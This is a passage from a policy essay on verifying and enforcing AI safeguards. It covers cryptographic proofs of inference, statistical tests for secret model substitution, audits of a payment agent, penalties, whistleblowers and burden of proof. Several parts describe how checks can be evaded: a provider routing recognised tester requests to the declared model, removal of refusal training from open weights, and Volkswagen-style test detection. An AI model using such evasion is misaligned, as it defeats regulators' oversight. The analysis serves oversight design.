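Until recently, such proofs were impractically slow. In April 2026, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) put their overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, which has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that FlashProve could also help verify agreements to slow AI development.

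Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a competing system and compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 32 billion weights |
| What one proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | About 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
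| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) from a 32-billion-weight model, at a cost of 6.4 cents. If a company's agent used one request of that size for each of 4,812 payments, proving them all would cost about $308 and take one chip just over five days.

A regulator could demand far fewer proofs. If it chose 300 replies at random after customers had received them, and the provider proved all 300, the regulator could use the 3/n formula to rule out substitution in more than 1% of replies. The 300 proofs would cost about $19. The regulator would need to get copies of the replies from customers, since the provider could otherwise generate convenient ones afterwards.

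Both systems require the provider to serve a modified model that calculates in whole numbers. In Solberg's tests of a 32-billion-weight model on ordinary text, the modified version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Inspectors who had examined the original would therefore have to test the modified version too. Solberg also calculates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the model's weights, which makes Sable unsuitable for routine use when the weights are secret.

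*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove, without modifying the model, which hidden instructions the provider gave it. That would cover more of what determines a chatbot's behaviour, but in one reported test the prototype took 450 seconds of chip time on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

Schemes that require less computation also prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that opens only the values along a path through the network. The proof is 3.4 MB and takes a verifier about 12 milliseconds to check.

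Proving that the approved model wrote a payment order does not show that the payment went through a check, because the provider could then send the bank a different order. The proof would help only if the bank required it with each order. For a simple check, a signature from a protected area serves the same purpose at much lower cost.

### Statistical tests of which model is running

A tester can look for signs of model substitution in a service's replies without the provider's cooperation. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a service secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The tester needs a copy of the declared model's weights to calculate how likely that model would be to produce each reply.

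Let sₜ be the surprise of the token at position t, which is high if the declared model gave that token a low probability. Let Hₜ be the average surprise the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² its variance. The score for a whole reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Replies from the declared model should score around zero, while a reply from another model may score much higher. Honest services vary, for example in how much randomness they add when choosing words, so the test first finds the level of randomness that brings the average score closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that number with the counts from a range of honest configurations.

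One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. Across 26 apparently honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, so a regulator that audited that service every week would wrongly flag it three or four times a year. When 10% of replies came from another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

The test almost completely failed in one of the other cases, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. It never detected the substitution at a 10% rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This is worrying for a regulator, because a provider that quietly keeps some customers on an old version is making the same substitution.

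*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software-only tests unreliable for detecting subtle model substitutions. It also notes that a service's behaviour can change even when the provider hasn't replaced the model. A provider that recognises a tester's requests can send those to the declared model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

These tests are useful for choosing whom to inspect, but they provide almost no evidence about a payment check, because a payment order contains too little text to identify even the model that wrote it.

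### Following a payment agent through an update

Suppose inspectors have approved system A, and a public register lists the hashes of the code and settings for its check. The bank accepts only orders that the approved check has signed. Over the following months, the provider and one of its customers make five changes.

| Change | What happens to the registered hashes | Is a new inspection needed? |
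|---|---|---|
| The provider installs a newer planning model | They stay the same | No, if the model gets no extra access |
| The provider patches a library that the check uses | The code's hash changes | Yes, repeat the forbidden-order test |
| The provider lets the check accept prices 5% above those agreed | The settings' hash changes | Yes, and the check should fail |
| The customer adds a supplier | They stay the same, because supplier records aren't in the hash | No, but the customer should log who added it |
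| The customer connects an account at another bank | They stay the same | Yes, for the new route |

The regulator would learn of the library patch and the new price setting even if the provider didn't report them. Either change gives the check a new hash, so its next attestation would fail and the bank would stop accepting its orders. The provider therefore has to register the new version before using it. This works only if the machine must attest again whenever the check restarts and the new version does not inherit the old one's key.

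The second bank account is harder to notice. The new bank may not require signatures, and then no hash or attestation will reveal the missing safeguard. If the law requires every bank to ask whether an AI agent will use an account, a customer who wants to avoid the rule at least has to lie.

Security patches need special treatment because delaying them leaves customers exposed, but rushing them makes mistakes more likely. Huawei's command for switching off protections, for example, arrived in a security fix. If the check is ordinary code, it needs no exemption, because the forbidden-order test is quick. If the check is a language model, the regulator could let the provider install the patch immediately but cap payments at a low amount until the day-long test finished.

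Many providers also release a new version to a few customers first, so several versions run at once. The regulator could allow this if the provider registered each version, but it should limit the number. Otherwise its inspectors could end up like HCSEC's, who analysed five versions of what was supposed to be one product.

### Undeclared systems and international agreements

A register covers only declared systems. A company could show the regulator an approved agent while running an unapproved one on other computers. This problem is more serious between states, which may not trust each other's regulators or chip makers.

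*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two verification tasks. The first is checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, which requires evidence about which models, data and code the chips used. The second is checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

They propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The sensors might reveal an undeclared use. If a data centre's power consumption implies much more computing than its declared work should need, someone has to explain the difference.

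Each layer is supposed to work largely on its own, so a state that defeats one still faces the others. But Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but it is unclear how well they would work.

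The proposal covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A payment agent could run on a handful of chips, so power meters would never reveal it. Domestic regulators have a better way to find undeclared payment agents, because payments have to pass through a bank.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so after release the provider can't control how people run it, and a recall order can't retrieve the copies. Users can leave out a safeguard that is separate software. If the safeguard is a trained tendency to refuse, they can often remove it with a little more training, as shown in experiments cited by Casper and colleagues.

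A hash can identify an unmodified copy of a model, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash, so a list of forbidden hashes is nearly useless against modified copies. A list of approved hashes works better, but only where somebody checks the system's hash against it before the system can act.

Open weights make some verification easier. Anyone can calculate the hash or the commitment that Sable uses without the provider's help, and any tester can run the declared model to see whether a hosting service has replaced it. A customer can therefore check an honest host of an open-weight model more easily than the provider of a model with secret weights. But a user who removes a safeguard on a private computer has no reason to allow these checks.

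The payment rule still works here because it applies to the agent, not the model. Anyone can download system A's model and build an agent without a check, but the bank will refuse that agent's orders. The same approach could work wherever an action needs someone else's approval.

Checks on deployed systems can't reach someone who needs nobody's approval to cause harm, such as a person using a model at home to write malware. In such cases, the regulator's last opportunity to act is before release, when it can have inspectors remove the model's safeguards and judge the model by what it does without them.

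## Penalties, whistleblowers and the burden of proof when inspection can miss violations

Inspectors will miss some sham safeguards, and a regulator can't inspect every provider. A provider that is tempted to cheat will therefore weigh the risk. Suppose it gains G by leaving out a required check, the regulator finds out with probability p, and the fine is F. A provider that cares only about money will comply if

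p × F > G.

The fine therefore deters cheating once p exceeds G/F.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider of general-purpose models faces a fine of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose leaving out a check saves €20 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks €300 million, so the fine deters it once the chance of detection exceeds about 7%. A regulator could reach 7% by inspecting one provider in ten, if its inspections found 70% of violations. A provider with a turnover below €500 million risks at most €15 million, which is less than it saves, so the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

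Small providers are a little easier to deter if the regulator also makes them install the check, because they then lose the saving as well. The condition becomes p × (F + G) > G, and the required chance of detection is 20/35, or about 57%. Most small providers would also save much less than €20 million. If the saving is €1 million, a fine of €15 million deters at a detection chance of about 7% again. It is harder to deter a small firm with a lot to gain, such as a start-up that could beat its rivals to market by skipping the check.

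False alarms weaken deterrence because providers that comply may still be fined. If the regulator wrongly fines compliant providers with probability f, deterrence requires (p − f) × F > G. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the large provider's threshold rises from about 7% to about 8%.

Actual fines may also be far below the maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the large provider expected a fine of €30 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed two thirds to deter it.

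The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is finable on its own. A refusal is also impossible to hide, so a large provider with a sham safeguard may do better to let the inspectors in, which suits the regulator, and hope they miss the sham. But the AI Act doesn't require a payment check, so none of these fines would punish a provider merely for leaving one out.

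### Penalties in the American states

The American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The Act also imposes $1,000 a day for failing to file the required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. Illinois copied New York's main penalties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its governor signed the law in July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

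Amendments cut the maximum penalty in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York also lowered its maximums, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed if cheating saves 20 million (euros or dollars) |
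|---|---|---|
| EU, model provider with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | About 7% |
| EU, model provider with turnover below €500 million | €15 million | No chance is high enough |
| California | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough for one violation |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No chance is high enough for one violation |

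These state penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that. California would have to prove more than 20 separate violations for its penalties to exceed a saving of $20 million. New York would have to prove eight, if a court counted seven of them as later violations.

The state laws don't prescribe particular safeguards either. A developer breaks them by failing to publish or file a required document, making a materially false statement, not reporting an incident, or departing from its own published safety framework. A developer could therefore be penalised for leaving out an independent check only if its framework had promised one, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

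### What the calculation leaves out

A large company may fear losing customers more than a fine, but it will lose them only if they hear about the missing safeguard and care about it. A business customer that has never lost money to fraud may not care.

The calculation also treats the provider as one person. A manager whose bonus depends on launching on time doesn't pay the company's fine, and may have left by the time anyone discovers the sham check. Personal fines or prison sentences would change the manager's incentives, but the penalties in the three state laws fall on the developer.

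Insolvency limits fines just as it limits liability. Raising the maximum fine makes no difference to a start-up that couldn't pay the existing maximum, so the regulator has to raise the chance of detection or make the firm set money aside before deployment.

Some providers break the rule by mistake because they wrongly believe their check works. They don't think they are taking a risk, so the inequality doesn't describe their choice. The EU's fines apply only to intentional or negligent breaches, which protects providers that took reasonable care. The threat of a fine may encourage mistaken providers to test more, but it may also discourage them from reporting faults they find.

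### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen broke a US rule about the internals of cars. The Clean Air Act prohibits defeat devices, which reduce the effectiveness of a car's emission controls in normal driving. Manufacturers applying for the certificate they needed to sell a car had to disclose any software that altered how those controls worked. Regulators also had a laboratory test for emissions.

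According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel vehicles that turned on full emissions controls only during emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's notice, according to which the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position helped because a car tested in a laboratory drives on rollers and doesn't need to be steered.

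The first affected cars were from the 2009 model year, and for years they passed emissions tests. Then researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly met it. The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much.

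The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. The California Air Resources Board's statement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of far larger sums for buying back cars and compensating owners. US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years.

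The prospect of large penalties did not deter the people responsible, presumably because they thought nobody would find out. Regulators learned that something was wrong from road measurements, not from reading the software, and their power to withhold certificates got the company to explain it. An AI regulator could also combine measurements with the power to withhold approval, and it wouldn't have to prove how a system worked before demanding an explanation.

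Volkswagen's cars were easier to expose than system B would be. They exceeded the emissions limit in ordinary driving, so a few road trips were enough to reveal the violation, whereas system B may fail only when a skilled fraudster attacks it. Anyone can also hire a car and measure its exhaust, but outsiders can't watch a company's agent pay invoices.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told manufacturers it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. Unpredictable tests raise p, the probability of detection, even if the regulator tests only a few cars, because every manufacturer has to worry about them.

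### How banks reported on their own risk models

Volkswagen hid something the law plainly banned. Firms can also weaken a rule without hiding anything, if it relies on numbers they calculate themselves. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) measured this in German banking in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. From 2007, under international rules called Basel II, German banks could use their own models to work out how much capital they needed. The models estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied, but they made about half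 of the loans.

The banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time. They also had to report estimates for portfolios still awaiting approval, although those estimates did not affect their capital. Behn and colleagues could therefore find a firm that had borrowed from two banks, where the estimate determined the capital requirement at only one of them. Both banks were estimating the chance that this firm would default in the next year.

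For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement. For a borrower of typical risk, the lower estimates reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. The averages for all loans by the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 differ in the same direction.

| | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
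| Share of loans that defaulted, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Supervisors approved the better models earlier, and those models were in fact better at telling which borrowers would default. This is evidence against the explanation that the underestimates arose because banks moved their worst models first. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain.

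Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered them. The problem was worse in new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. In their view, the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and the gap was wider where the rules gave them more of it.

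The paper acknowledges that other interpretations are possible, and it doesn't weigh the costs against benefits such as extra lending. Still, the comparison within the same firm and year is unusually good evidence that a firm's reports become less accurate when the regulator ties financial consequences to them, even after officials have approved the method.

For AI, the lesson applies most directly to scores that providers calculate themselves, such as the error rate of a payment check. A provider could improve its score without lying by choosing easy test orders. In the study, the bias was weaker for the 0.1% of firms that had an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the self-calculated figure with that rating. The group is tiny, but the explanation is plausible, and a regulator can easily provide a similar comparison by choosing some of the test orders itself.

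### Declarations and records

A regulator could require a named executive to sign a statement that every payment passes through a working check, and to list the tests that support it. If the statement is false, the regulator can penalise it without having to show that the missing check caused any loss.

California, New York and Illinois already prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. All three exempt statements made in good faith, though California and New York also require the statement to have been reasonable under the circumstances. These exceptions protect honest mistakes, but they may also reward executives for not asking questions. Requiring a declaration to name the tests, their dates and the people who ran them would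 make it harder for executives to claim ignorance.

Records give a regulator more time to discover a violation. Suppose the regulator has a 3% chance each year of finding a sham check. If the evidence lasts one year, the chance of discovery is 3%, which is too low to deter even the large provider in the EU example. If the provider has to keep the evidence for five years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which is enough to deter that provider.

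The useful records for an architecture rule would be old versions of the check's code, its settings and test results, and the data used to train any safeguard into the model's weights. The California and New York laws require much less. Developers who redact documents they publish must keep the unredacted versions for five years. A law that requires fuller records should also punish missing records as heavily as the violation they could reveal, since a provider with a sham check could otherwise gain by deleting the evidence.

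### Incident reports and audits

Regulators can use incident reports to decide where to look. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California. New York allows only 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours. If lives are in immediate danger, all three states require a report within 24 hours.

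The definition of an incident is narrow, however. In California and New York, it covers stolen weights or loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. An agent's loss of $50 million to a fraudster would probably not qualify. The California Assembly's analysis notes that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, so the state will not hear about many near misses.

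Europe's reporting duty may have gaps too. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face, and that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Under an architecture rule, the provider should also report whether the required safeguard was running and what it did. A bank could report suspicious payments separately, so that the regulator doesn't depend on the provider to notice them.

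Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028, with rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Large developers therefore cannot avoid inspection, though an auditor may still miss a violation.

### Whistleblowers

Building a fake check usually takes several people. If ten employees know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. In practice the chances depend on each other, because if a company fires the first person who speaks up, the others will probably stay quiet. A report can also tell inspectors which component to test.

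SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that a report does not go to anyone accused in it.

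SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who had built a sham payment check might not qualify. Such an engineer still has some protection, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. The whistleblower provisions originally included contractors, but they were removed before the bill passed.

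California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as Illinois' advance on California. The firm also says New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, but a missing payment check is not such a breach.

SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers, and its low fines would also limit what a reward scheme could offer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which can make up for a ruined career. The same share of a $1 million penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to come forward.

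### Making the provider prove compliance

Every tool described so far requires the regulator to find the violation. A law could instead keep a system off the market until its provider proves that it complies. Who has the burden of proof matters most when an inspection is inconclusive, because a system that nobody can assess stays in use unless the provider has to prove compliance.

The provider is usually in a better position to supply the proof, because it knows how it built the system, has the records, and can make the system easy to inspect. Similar reasoning underlies SB 53's requirement that an employer prove why it dismissed a whistleblower. Requiring proof before deployment is also effective against a start-up that couldn't pay a fine, and it gives providers a reason to cooperate, since delay means lost sales. Volkswagen, for example, made its admission when it needed certificates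 for its next cars.

New York's disclosure statement looks a little like such a permit, but the only contents the law lists for it are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

The main objection is that nobody can currently prove that a large model has no hidden goal or that no wording will ever get past its refusals. A law that demanded such proof would amount to a ban on large models, because even a careful provider couldn't comply. A legislature that wants a ban should vote for one openly. Demanding impossible proof would also give officials too much discretion, because they would have to decide which inadequate evidence to accept.

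A law should put the burden of proof on providers only for claims that tests and code inspection can support, and should say in advance how much evidence is enough. System A's provider can show that its model has no bank password, that every order passes through a short piece of code, and that the code blocks at least 9,999 in 10,000 forbidden orders. These claims can be checked because they concern an existing component and allow for some errors. The provider can't show that the model will never propose a fraudulent payment.

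Proving compliance costs money, and a large company can afford it more easily than a start-up. The regulator could narrow this gap by publishing test tools and accepting standard checks that it has already examined.

### Limited and temporary permits

Suppose a start-up sells an agent whose fraud check is itself a trained model. The check has done well in tests, but nobody can prove how it will handle new kinds of fraud. Instead of banning the agent, the regulator could let it operate on a small scale and require more evidence before it expands.

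Spending limits could be based on how much compensation the provider can pay. If there are 200 customers and each customer's agent can spend at most €10,000 a month, their combined losses can't exceed €2 million a month. A start-up that sets aside €2 million, or buys insurance for that amount, can compensate everyone even if every payment goes to a fraudster, as long as someone notices the fraud within the month. Something outside the agent, such as the bank, has to enforce the limit.

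The permit should expire unless the provider renews it, so that the burden of proof stays with the provider. Otherwise the regulator would have to justify withdrawing a product that customers rely on. Renewal could depend on results from live use, a new inspection and confirmation that the provider has reported every change made to the check. As the evidence improves, the regulator could raise the spending limit.

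A good record under a low limit is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A fraudster who finds a weakness may wait until the agent can pay out €1 million rather than exploiting it for €10,000. The provider also has a strong incentive to behave well while the permit is temporary. The regulator should therefore raise the limit in steps and test the agent against new attacks at each step.

Small-scale use also doesn't help if one failure could kill thousands of people, or if the provider plans to release the weights, which it can't take back. If a provider can't prove in advance that such a system meets the rule, the regulator has to refuse permission or accept the risk.
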